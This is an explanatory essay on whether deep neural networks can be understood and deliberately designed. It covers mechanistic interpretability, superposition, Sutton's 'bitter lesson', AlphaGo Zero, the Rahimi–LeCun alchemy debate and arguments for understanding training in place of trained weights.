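# Can Deep Neural Networks Be Understood and Deliberately Designed, Rather Than Only Trained?

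## What people design in a neural network and what training fills in

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a very large number of multiplications and additions. People write the outline of the program, and a training procedure finds the numbers used in the multiplications, called weights, by repeatedly correcting them on examples. The people who wrote that procedure can run the trained network, copy it and inspect every weight, but they usually cannot explain how the weights produce a particular answer.

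The part people design is much smaller than the part training fills in. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. In *microgpt*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy likewise fitted the full algorithm for training and running a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, into 200 lines of Python, and wrote that "Everything else is just efficiency." That is true of the algorithm, but what a large model learns about chemistry or French is stored in its weights, not in the code.

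Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei quotes his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". People disagree about whether this will always be true of neural networks or is only true for now, and about whether it matters to anyone who simply wants a network that works better.

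### From a neuron to a transformer

The basic unit is the neuron, which computes ReLU(w·x + b), where x is a list of input numbers and w is a list of weights, one for each input. The term w·x is the sum of each input times its weight, the bias b shifts that sum, and ReLU replaces a negative total with zero. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. Inputs of 1 and 3 give 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. It is easy to see that this neuron responds when the first input is large compared with the second. Working out what a neuron does is harder when there are millions of them and their inputs are the outputs of other neurons.

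A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same input, and a deep network stacks layers so that the outputs of one become the inputs of the next. Without the ReLU step, the whole stack would be equivalent to a single linear layer. The neurons' outputs for a given input are called activations. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

Today's language models use an architecture called the transformer, which cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector (a list of numbers). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a running total at each token position, called the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from this total and adds its output back in. Some layers consist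 of ordinary neurons that work on one position at a time, while attention layers move information between positions. Attention layers are made up of attention heads. Each head computes how strongly the current token should draw on each earlier one, then adds information from those tokens to the current position in those proportions. One set of weights determines where the information comes from, and a separate set determines what information moves.

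A last matrix converts the final total into a score for every possible next token. Elhage and Nanda's group illustrate the role of the layers by removing them all. The remaining network predicts from the current token alone, so at best it can learn which tokens tend to follow it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Any prediction that depends on an earlier token requires attention.

Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how wrong the output is; for a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

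w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η the size of the step. The procedure repeats this over a great many examples. Nothing in the rule mentions edges, dogs or grammar, and nothing in it rewards weights that a person could read.

### What researchers look for inside

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and found neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to a different orientation, and together they cover the full range of orientations. A feature can be represented by a single neuron, but more generally it is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. In word vectors, for example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as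 if one direction stood for gender.

Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three. The first counts any function of the input, which is too broad because "cat plus car" would qualify. The second counts only properties that people understand, which is too narrow because AlphaFold, the protein-structure network, might rely on some chemistry that nobody has yet described. Elhage and colleagues loosely settle on the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admit that it is slightly circular. The choice matters because if features were understandable by definition, no network could contain an incomprehensible one, and this would partly settle whether people can understand networks without anyone examining them.

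A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, and its incoming weights are positive for windows in the upper part of its field of view and for wheels in the lower part. In Amodei's example from language models, the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin".

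Neural networks are not generally this easy to interpret. One layer after the car neuron, InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, which lets a layer store more features than it has neurons. Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them could represent 25 different connections, and the weight alone does not show which of them matter.

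Elhage and Hume's group reproduced the effect in a network small enough to draw. It has to squeeze five features into two numbers and then recover them, by the formula

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W is the matrix of weights and x̂ the reconstruction of the input x. When the features are nearly always present, training keeps the two most important and drops the other three. When each feature is absent from 80 per cent of inputs, the network stores four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stores all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

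Superposition works well as long as features are rarely active together, as a small example shows. Five features can be represented in two dimensions by arrows of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active, the reading along its own arrow is 1, the reading along each neighbouring arrow is about 0.31, and the reading along each of the two far arrows is about −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of about −0.31 removes the neighbours' readings. But if two features that are not neighbours are active together, their arrows add up to one that points exactly at the feature between them, so the network outputs that absent feature instead of the two that are present. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which works with the same model but gives all features equal importance, distinguishes a partial regime, in which the network represents more features than it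 has dimensions but not all of them, from a full regime, in which it represents them all.

Larger layers have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It is uncertain how far the neat geometry carries over to them, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones.

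One standard tool for this problem is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few entries from a long list of directions. On the pentagon model, it should recover five directions from two numbers. Amodei reports that Anthropic used the method to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". He adds that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so this list of features is mostly incomplete.

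A probe instead starts with a property that a person has picked in advance. Suppose a researcher collects a model's activations on French and English sentences and trains a simple classifier to tell the two languages apart. If the classifier sorts new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about the language. The model may not use that information, though, because probes detect correlations rather than causes, as Sharkey and colleagues warn.

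Researchers test what a component causes by ablating it, which means removing or replacing it and measuring what changes. This works well in the pentagon model. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), each column of W is used only when its own feature is present, so researchers can delete the columns for absent features with little effect on the output. Ablations are harder to interpret in large networks. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) lists self-repair among the obstacles. When a researcher alters one component, the rest of the network can compensate, so a small change in the output is poor evidence that the component did nothing. Researchers can also amplify a feature. When Anthropic did this with a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in one of its models, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

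### Three meanings of "understand"

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a trained network by its internal features and circuits. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that humans can understand. This definition does not specify what "understand" requires, and people in the field use the word for at least three achievements.

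The most modest standard for understanding a network is prediction. A person who has used a chatbot for a month can often guess what it will answer without knowing how it works inside. Sharkey and colleagues require the prediction to come from knowledge of the network's mechanisms, and they say it should hold even on arbitrary inputs. They also accept success at other practical goals, such as control or better network design. Philosophers of science have long doubted that prediction alone is enough. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding, and gives the example of a neural network, which may forecast the result of an experiment without representing any explicit theory that explains it.

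According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a mechanistic description identifies the parts of a system, the causal interactions between them and the organisation through which they produce the behaviour. Every language model multiplies matrices, so that fact doesn't explain any particular answer. A printout of the weights leaves nothing out but doesn't explain an answer either, so a useful description has to be shorter than the thing it describes. Nobody knows how much shorter it can be. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that a satisfying description may not exist for every trained network, but that something more compressed than the full list of weights and activity values should exist.

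The most demanding standard of understanding is being able to rebuild a network by hand. Lillicrap and Kording imagine an intermediate language in which a programmer could write a strong image recogniser or Go player without training a network, but they note that no such language exists. Olah and colleagues have met this standard on a very small scale by setting the weights of a curve detector by hand, using their explanation of how it works. The copy behaved much like the original. However, they say the original circuit also contains many smaller weights whose role they do not understand, and a person who can rebuild a curve detector still cannot predict how the whole network will respond to a photograph.

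*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* proposes measuring understanding by how much it improves our ability to fix existing systems or train better ones. This is the most useful standard for questions about performance, but it is demanding, because an explanation can be correct without giving an engineer anything to do differently.

### Three meanings of "design"

"Design" also has a range of meanings. In the ordinary sense, people already design every network, because they choose the architecture, the kind of data and the training algorithm. Amodei compares these choices to the water, sunlight and trellis that a gardener provides for a plant. Olah, quoted in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), compares the weights to a compiled binary program and the architecture to the virtual machine that runs it. In his analogy, engineers have so far built the virtual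 machine and used gradient descent to produce the program.

People can also try to steer what a network learns in training, while still leaving gradient descent to set the weights. The interpretability company Goodfire calls its version of this "intentional design". It uses knowledge of a network's internals to guide what the network learns from each example.

Finally, people can set the weights directly, as with the handmade curve detector. Language models may now be able to do this too. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, describes work by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues in which language models, in particular OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, interpreted and modified another model's raw weights.

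A person can consistently accept one of these meanings and reject another. Lillicrap and Kording say that practitioners "undeniably" understand the code that trains a network, but that nobody they know grasps how the trained network works, so they could fairly answer yes or no when asked whether people understand neural networks. Similarly, an engineer may be proud of a carefully designed architecture and think it absurd to write weights by hand. Much of the argument therefore addresses claims the other side has not made. Showing that nobody could write a language model by hand does not refute a researcher who claims only that looking inside a network helps to steer its training. Nor does explaining a circuit well answer a sceptic who asks which network became better because of the explanation.

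### Four positions

Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that building human understanding into a system holds back learning, and that general methods that use more computation perform better in the end. Lillicrap and Kording think people should try to understand the objectives, learning rules and architectures that produce a network, because these are compact and the trained weights probably are not. Olah, Amodei and others in mechanistic interpretability hold that trained networks contain mechanisms that people can find, describe and eventually use. Advocates of interpretability by design would build networks to be readable from the start.

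Olah's side and Lillicrap and Kording disagree about the factual question of whether the weights of a capable network have a description short enough for a person to work with. Even if such a description exists, Sutton's objection would still apply, since knowing how a network solves a problem may not help anyone make it solve the problem better. The disagreement with advocates of readable networks is over how much performance a network loses when people require it to be readable, and whether that loss grows or shrinks as networks get larger.

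## The case that human understanding gets in the way of learning

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), argues that the most effective methods in 70 years of AI research have ultimately been general ones that make use of computation. His reason is largely that the cost of computation falls exponentially. Researchers plan as if the amount available to them were fixed, because a typical project ends before the difference shows. If the cost halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years. A chess program gains a great deal if it can use that computation to search further or learn from more games, but a hand-written rule about chess doesn't benefit.

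Sutton describes a pattern in which researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a system. The system improves, which the researchers find satisfying. Later the improvement levels off, and the built-in knowledge begins to hold back further progress. Finally, an opposing approach based on scaling up search and learning overtakes the system. Sutton thinks the built-in knowledge does harm because it complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale. It also takes up researchers' time, and they become attached to what they have worked on.

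His first example is chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had pursued methods based on human understanding of the game. Sutton recalls that they were not good losers, and said that brute force was neither a general strategy nor how people played. Go followed the same course about 20 years later. In the 1970s DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entrants that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to hidden Markov models, which estimate from data how likely each sound is to follow another. Early computer vision looked for edges, cylinders or hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. According to Sutton, modern networks discard all of this, keep only "the notions of convolution and certain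 kinds of invariances", and perform much better.

Sutton draws a second lesson, about minds in general. He calls their contents "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and says researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. Instead, he says, they should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity. This claim goes well beyond the historical pattern. The chess and speech examples show which systems won, but a system could win by learning something quite simple that its designers had missed.

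### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go provides the cleanest test of Sutton's argument, because DeepMind built versions of one program with and without human knowledge. The original AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from a large collection of their games, then improved by playing against itself. Its designers also gave it hand-made descriptions of the board, such as how many empty points border a group of stones.

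David Silver and colleagues removed both the human games and the hand-made descriptions in AlphaGo Zero, which they presented in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). The program started from random play and received only the positions of the stones and the rules. Its network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. A search then uses the network to explore possible continuations and arrives at a better set of move probabilities, π. When the game is over, the program knows the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training reduces

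(z − v)² − π · log p

along with a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the network's estimate towards the actual result, and the second pulls its move choices towards those of the search. A better network makes the next search better, so the program produces its own increasingly good teacher.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind had also improved the network and the training method between the two versions, so this result does not isolate the effect of human data. DeepMind therefore trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professional moves better than the self-taught one, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. A longer-trained AlphaGo Zero also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm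 but started from human games and kept the hand-made board descriptions.

These results support Sutton's claim that even good human knowledge can hold a system back. Expert games gave the program a head start but also pulled it towards human habits. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human opening sequences and later dropped some of them for its own. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, a capturing pattern that beginners meet in their first lessons.

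DeepMind still used some human knowledge, however. It supplied the rules, arranged the input as a 19 by 19 grid, and used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the value of a Go position. The rules matter most because they provide a perfect simulator, which few other problems have, so a computer can generate unlimited games and score each one correctly.

### How much human design the winners contain

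The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that human ingenuity had moved into the structure of the network and the preparation of its training data. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard architecture for images, which has a built-in assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture. A Stanford AI Lab summary makes the same observation, drawing on a discussion between the linguist Christopher Manning and the deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun, who is best known for this architecture.

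This contribution greatly reduces the number of weights a layer has to learn. If a layer takes a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, produces an output of the same size, and has a separate weight for every pair of input and output pixels, it needs 10,000 × 10,000 weights, or 100 million. A convolution slides one small filter across the image and uses the same weights everywhere, so a 3 by 3 filter needs only nine. The network therefore doesn't have to learn to detect a vertical edge separately in each part of the image.

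Sutton mentions convolution himself, but it fits badly with his second lesson, that researchers should not build in symmetries. Convolution builds in the assumption that an image's meaning doesn't change when the image is shifted, which is a symmetry. One could defend him by distinguishing knowledge of what images contain from a general assumption that makes learning more efficient. But he does not make this distinction in the essay, and without it, "build in only the meta-methods" gives an engineer little help in deciding whether a particular design choice is acceptable.

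Deep Blue is also a less pure example than Sutton suggests. Michael Nielsen, a self-described non-expert outsider, points out in his notes on the essay that the machine evaluated roughly 200 million positions per second but judged them with about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge. If a rook stood behind a pawn that might capture an enemy pawn, one feature gave the rook about half the value it would have on an open file. Deep Blue's builders said this feature was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. Many others came from experts who had analysed games that Deep Blue's predecessors lost. Nielsen concludes that both search and chess knowledge contributed to Deep Blue's victory.

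He accepts that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also taught itself chess, supports Sutton's long-run claim. But he objects to the word "ultimately", which could mean five years or a hundred. He guesses, admittedly without evidence, that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. If so, the chess researchers who added human knowledge were right to do so at the time, and someone building a system now needs to know whether computers are yet powerful enough to make such knowledge unnecessary. Sutton could answer that he grants the short-term gain in the second step of his pattern. He does, but his argument gives no way to tell in advance when methods that rely on human knowledge will fall behind.

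Nielsen also reports a counterexample from the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who told him that some problems in lattice field theory, which simulates particles on a grid, are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning but manageable once researchers build in the known symmetries. Without these, the network seems to need far more data and computation, perhaps exponentially more. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to express mathematically. This explains Sutton's examples rather well. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a face a face, so learning could improve on the hand-written attempts, which were poor approximations. It could not improve on a symmetry of physics in the same way, because the symmetry is exact.

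### Language models and Sutton's own doubts

Language models are often cited as the greatest success of Sutton's lesson. A 2026 reassessment in Econlib counts them as evidence for it because earlier language systems relied on linguistic rules, while GPT-3 and its successors combine generic architectures with enormous amounts of text and computation. These models did outperform the rule-based systems, but the text they learn from is full of human knowledge.

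In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers (2026) distinguishes two readings of Sutton. The soft reading is that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation. The hard reading is that scale is all anyone needs, and she doubts that many language researchers seriously hold it. She objects mainly to the soft reading as applied to language models. Sutton was writing about the knowledge that researchers put into their systems, which leaves out the knowledge that everyone else put into the training data.

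Rogers traces the mistake to the analogy with games. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs and select which positions to train on. But a model can learn from a text only after somebody has written it, and the text's quality depends on what the writer was trying to achieve. Rogers argues that synthetic text still depends on people, because the model that generates it learned from them. She also criticizes "data ablations", in which developers vary the training data and keep the mixture that does best on chosen benchmarks. She thinks this resembles the old practice of writing hundreds of language rules by hand, except that developers now select examples of the patterns instead of writing the patterns down.

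The comparison with hand-written rules goes a little too far. Unlike someone who writes a rule, a person who selects a million documents does not know most of what the model will learn from them. Rogers's objection still limits what anyone can infer from AlphaGo Zero. Removing human games made a Go program stronger because the rules of Go, not human games, define winning. In French or contract law, human usage largely defines a correct answer, so no equivalent experiment is possible. Mathematics and programming are closer to Go because a computer can check many of the answers.

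Sutton has expressed similar doubts. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025, he called it "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. In the passage that Rogers quotes, he said they clearly use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He wondered whether they would reach the limits of the available data and be replaced by systems that get more data from experience than from people. If so, language models could be the human-knowledge approach in the next round of his four-step pattern, doing well now and levelling off later.

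Sutton objects to the training goal as well as the supply of text. Rogers reports that he generally rejects predicting the next token as a valid goal and wants systems to learn from experience in the real world. In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask summarises Sutton as reasoning that babies and animals do not learn by imitation, so models that imitate people are the wrong approach. Trask accepts the premise but replies that starting without what evolution and culture have already discovered would take an extraordinary amount of computation. Rogers adds that a customer-service chatbot learning from experience would make its mistakes on real customers. She also cites the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who argues that current reinforcement learning on language models takes more knowledge engineering than the original training on text.

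Neither reply refutes Sutton's prediction, because he has always expected knowledge-rich systems to need fewer resources at first. But they do show that the most capable general systems of recent years are not evidence that human knowledge gets in the way. These systems still use human knowledge, which they learn from human writing instead of having people program it in.

### Results before theory

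Another argument against waiting for understanding comes from the history of engineering. In 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht won an award for a ten-year-old paper at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the leading machine-learning conference. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he granted that alchemists had made real discoveries, including metallurgy and glass-making, but he wanted systems that affect healthcare and elections to rest on rigorous knowledge.

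In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, calls Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He lists inventions that came before the theory that explains them: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He thinks this order is normal, since theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only when they have become important in practice.

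LeCun also thinks that a preference for theory has already done damage. By his account, machine-learning researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked well in many situations, because nobody could prove that training would converge. Researchers moved to methods with mathematical guarantees instead. He compares this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. This episode is the most direct historical evidence that demanding understanding can reduce performance, and it does not depend on the price of computation.

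His opponents were not making that demand, however. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (Recht, 2017) explains that by rigour Recht and Rahimi mainly meant better experiments, not more mathematics, and that they were asking for "more effort in justification, not less invention". One of their examples is that architectures and training methods have adapted to each other. Practitioners adjust an architecture until gradient descent can train it. A new training algorithm may then reduce training error faster but do worse on new data, because practitioners have selected architectures that suit the old algorithm. An engineer who doesn't know this could easily blame the new algorithm.

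Rahimi told LeCun that alchemical approaches were important, and that he was asking for simple experiments and simple theorems so that newcomers could learn what experts know by intuition. LeCun agreed about the teaching but, as Synced reported, doubted that neural networks would have simple theorems of their own. He compared them to fluid flow and to the motion of three bodies under gravity, where the equations are known but no neat formula solves them in general. The comparison gives reason to expect untidy explanations rather than none, since engineers still design aircraft by simulating fluid flow.

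The steam engine does not settle the matter in LeCun's favour either. Thermodynamics came after James Watt, but engineers then learned from it a limit that trial and error had not shown them. No engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and releases it at T₂ can turn more than 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engineer who knows this works on raising T₁ or lowering T₂ instead of looking for a design that beats the limit. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) likewise compares alchemy with cryptography before the theories of Claude Shannon and of Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, which changed what cryptographers could build.

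Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, provided the most quoted example of a result without a theory. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), he changed the layers of ordinary neurons. Leaving out biases, such a layer computes

U · ReLU(Wx)

where x is its input and W and U are matrices of weights. Shazeer's variants compute

U · (g(Wx) ⊙ Vx)

where V is another matrix of weights, g is a function such as ReLU, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If W gives a neuron the value 3 and V gives it the value 2, then with ReLU as g the neuron outputs 6. If W gives it −1, it outputs 0 whatever V gives. One matrix therefore controls how much of the other's signal gets through. Shazeer kept the number of weights about the same, found that the variants predicted text better, and offered no explanation. He wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

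Many developers of large language models adopted one of his variants anyway. The remark is a joke, but it accurately describes how people work in much of the field. Someone tries a change, a benchmark improves, and other people copy it. In a 2018 news report excerpted by Bownds (2018), Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind complained that a paper that beats a benchmark is more likely to be published than one that helps explain how the software works inside. Improvements that came from understanding may therefore be rare partly because few people have looked for them.

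### Testing or interpreting

Rahimi and LeCun argued mostly about the theory of training methods. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), a survey of interpretability research, quotes LeCun's remark about engineering preceding theory to illustrate the view that explaining large networks remains out of reach. LeCun did not express that view in his reply to Rahimi. He discussed explaining individual models at the same conference, in a debate with Rich Caruana and Patrice Simard, where he argued that interpretability is not necessary for machine learning.

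According to a commenter on *now andy hear one* (2018), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, LeCun's main point in the debate was that testing is what matters in the end. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. In a later conversation about medicine, reported by Nabla, LeCun again preferred clinical trials to explanations.

Caruana replied that people can find some faults in the tests themselves only if they can interpret the model. His example came from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A rule-based system learned that asthma lowers the risk. In fact, fewer asthma patients died because the hospital gave them intensive care. Nautilus quotes Caruana and colleagues as saying that the neural networks had certainly learned the same rule, but nobody could see it in them. Learning this false rule would have raised a model's score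 on an ordinary accuracy test, because the asthma patients in the test came from the same hospital and had received the same extra care.

LeCun conceded only that people have to be careful in testing. He could fairly say that a trial in which the model decided who received intensive care would have exposed the mistake. But that trial would have harmed patients, and reading one line of a rule takes almost no effort. The blogger makes a similar distinction. He wants to interpret the models in his own field because collecting new data there places a burden on science or on people. He sees no reason to do so for problems like Go, where data is practically unlimited and free. For a Go program, winning games is both the test and the purpose. Interpretation can improve performance where the available test differs from the job people want done.

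### From "do not build it in" to "do not look"

Sutton's lesson is about what people should build into a system before it learns. The conclusion that they should not examine what the system has learned needs another premise, such as that people can use these findings only by building them into the next system as fixed content. If a researcher discovered how a network recognises curves and then built fixed, hand-made curve detectors into every new network, Sutton's objection would fully apply.

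But people can use findings in other ways. Suppose a researcher finds that a network uses thousands of weights to copy a word from earlier in a sentence, and that it learns to do this slowly. She could look for an architecture or training method that makes copying easier to learn, and still let the network learn when to copy. The abstract for *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the NIPS symposium that hosted the 2017 debate, gives a similar hypothetical example, in which designers discover that a crime-prediction model relies on the geometry of clusters of past crimes and use this to build a better predictor. Hand-coding the clusters would break Sutton's rule, but collecting data that shows them more clearly would not. Brent Buckner, a reader, commented below the Econlib article that calling for better learning algorithms is "in no way a refutation of the Bitter Lesson."

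Sutton's evidence is also about knowledge that researchers drew from their own expertise and intuitions. He says that building in "how we think we think" does not work, and his examples come from chess, speech and vision. Someone who takes a trained network apart is studying a solution that learning has already found. That solution may be unlike anything a person would have thought of, so the failures of the 1970s are weak evidence about its value.

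Sutton's second lesson bears more directly on whether networks can be understood. If the contents of a trained network are irredeemably complex, examining them will produce either an incomplete account or a description as long as the weights. Sutton's historical cases do not establish that the contents are this complex. Olah and colleagues rebuilt a curve detector by hand, which shows that at least some learned contents are simple, but not that most are.

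The remaining objection is that analysis takes time. Sutton writes of building in human knowledge and making use of more computation that "time spent on one is time not spent on the other", and this applies to interpreting networks as much as to writing chess rules. A laboratory could reasonably decide that a month of analysis is worth less than a month spent on a larger training run, even if the analysis would succeed. Sutton also writes that building in knowledge "always helps in the short term", which implies that an early improvement from studying a small network would prove little unless it persisted, or grew, as models and computing budgets increased.

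Sutton's argument leaves room for researchers to study how learning works. He wants them to design methods of discovery, and his last objection to building in knowledge is that doing so makes it "harder to see how the discovering process can be done."

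## The case for understanding training instead of the trained network

Sutton wants researchers to study how systems discover things rather than what they discover. Lillicrap and Kording give nearly the same advice, based on how long an explanation has to be. They think that understanding something requires a short description of it, at least so far. A network's architecture, loss function and learning rule can be described briefly, but the two suspect that the weights it learns for many interesting tasks cannot.

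### How short a description can be

Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. For Go, nobody knows a compact way to judge a position, and people have largely failed to condense good play into instructional books. Lillicrap and Kording describe knowledge of Go as heavy-tailed, meaning that whichever few rules a player has learned, the remaining ones still contain a lot of information about how to play better.

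Everyday knowledge looks more like Go than like tic-tac-toe. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often in the hands of children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. None of these facts follows from the others, so a system has to store each one. Most of the information in a network that recognises objects comes from the world in the same way, and a complete description of the network has to include it. They also cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Researchers could not readily get below about 100,000 weights, and people still could not understand the smaller networks.

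The argument is stronger for the facts a network stores than for how it works. A telephone directory is also hard to compress, but one sentence can explain how to find a name in it. A network could apply a short procedure to a long list of stored facts, and someone who knew the procedure would understand much about the network without learning the list. The figure of 100,000 weights doesn't rule this out, because it covers everything the network needs to keep its accuracy, including the facts. Lillicrap and Kording say that people may eventually understand an ImageNet network, but also that researchers might look for a proof that this is impossible.

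Lillicrap and Kording are sceptical of a popular analogy between the brain and a gas. Nobody can list the state of every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure are enough to predict how the gas behaves, and some neuroscientists hope for a similar mid-level description of the brain. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of everything that has happened since the animal's birth.

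In 2019 Lillicrap and Kording argued on practical grounds that a trained network is of little use beyond the task it already performs, whereas someone who knows the recipe for training it can change that recipe. They added that practitioners who looked inside networks mostly wanted to diagnose faults in training, for example by plotting activations to see whether learning had stalled. They judged that interpretability methods were still far from helping anyone improve a network's performance.

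### Direct fit

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that brains and artificial networks both succeed by closely fitting a huge number of examples, without working out the rules that produced them. This "direct fit" supports predicting new cases that lie among the examples already seen (interpolation), but not cases outside the range of those examples (extrapolation).

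They demonstrated the difference with a sine wave, which a formula with one adjustable number can describe. Their network had one input, three layers of 300 neurons and one output, for a total of 180,600 weights. They trained it on 10,000 points with x between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range accurately, but when they tested it on values from −15 to 15, it failed outside the training range. They then trained the same network on 30,000 points from a random walk, a curve with no rule behind it, covering the whole range from −15 to 15. It also predicted new points on that curve well.

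Hasson and colleagues conclude that a researcher who found something like a sine wave inside the first network would be rediscovering what the experimenters had put into the data. They see any readable rules in a network as by-products of fitting structured data. They also cite an experiment in which a network memorised the shuffled labels of its training photographs almost perfectly but could not label new photographs. The same architecture and learning rule produced a network that could when the labels were correct, so the difference came from the data.

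On this view, neural networks are "glass boxes", because people specify the architecture, the learning rule and the objective, and can inspect every weight. Hasson and colleagues quote Richard Feynman's line "What I cannot create, I do not understand", and compare training to evolution, in which a few principles account for a wide variety of organisms. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* builds on this idea, using simulations to argue that direct fit is a viable way to learn to see. It describes such models as conceptually simple, though complex in their parameters.

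The comparison with evolution also supports the opposite conclusion. Natural selection explains why animals have hearts, but physicians learned that the heart circulates blood by examining hearts, more than two centuries before Darwin. Creating something does not always bring understanding either, since a dog breeder can produce a new breed without knowing how a liver works. The sine-wave experiment shows only that one small network did not learn a general rule. Small transformers trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) do learn a procedure, which researchers have written out. Hasson and colleagues offer direct fit only as the basis of fast, automatic abilities such as recognising a face, and leave open how people get from there to mathematics or laws of nature.

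### Learning mechanics

Neither argument supplies a quantitative theory of training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that one is emerging, and call it learning mechanics. It would start from the architecture, data, task and learning rule, and predict coarse statistics of the training process, internal representations, final weights and performance. They want its predictions to be testable and useful to engineers, and its limits to be explicit. This use of the analogy with gases is more modest than the one Lillicrap and Kording criticised, because a theory can predict how quickly a network's loss will fall without containing what the network has learned about balloons.

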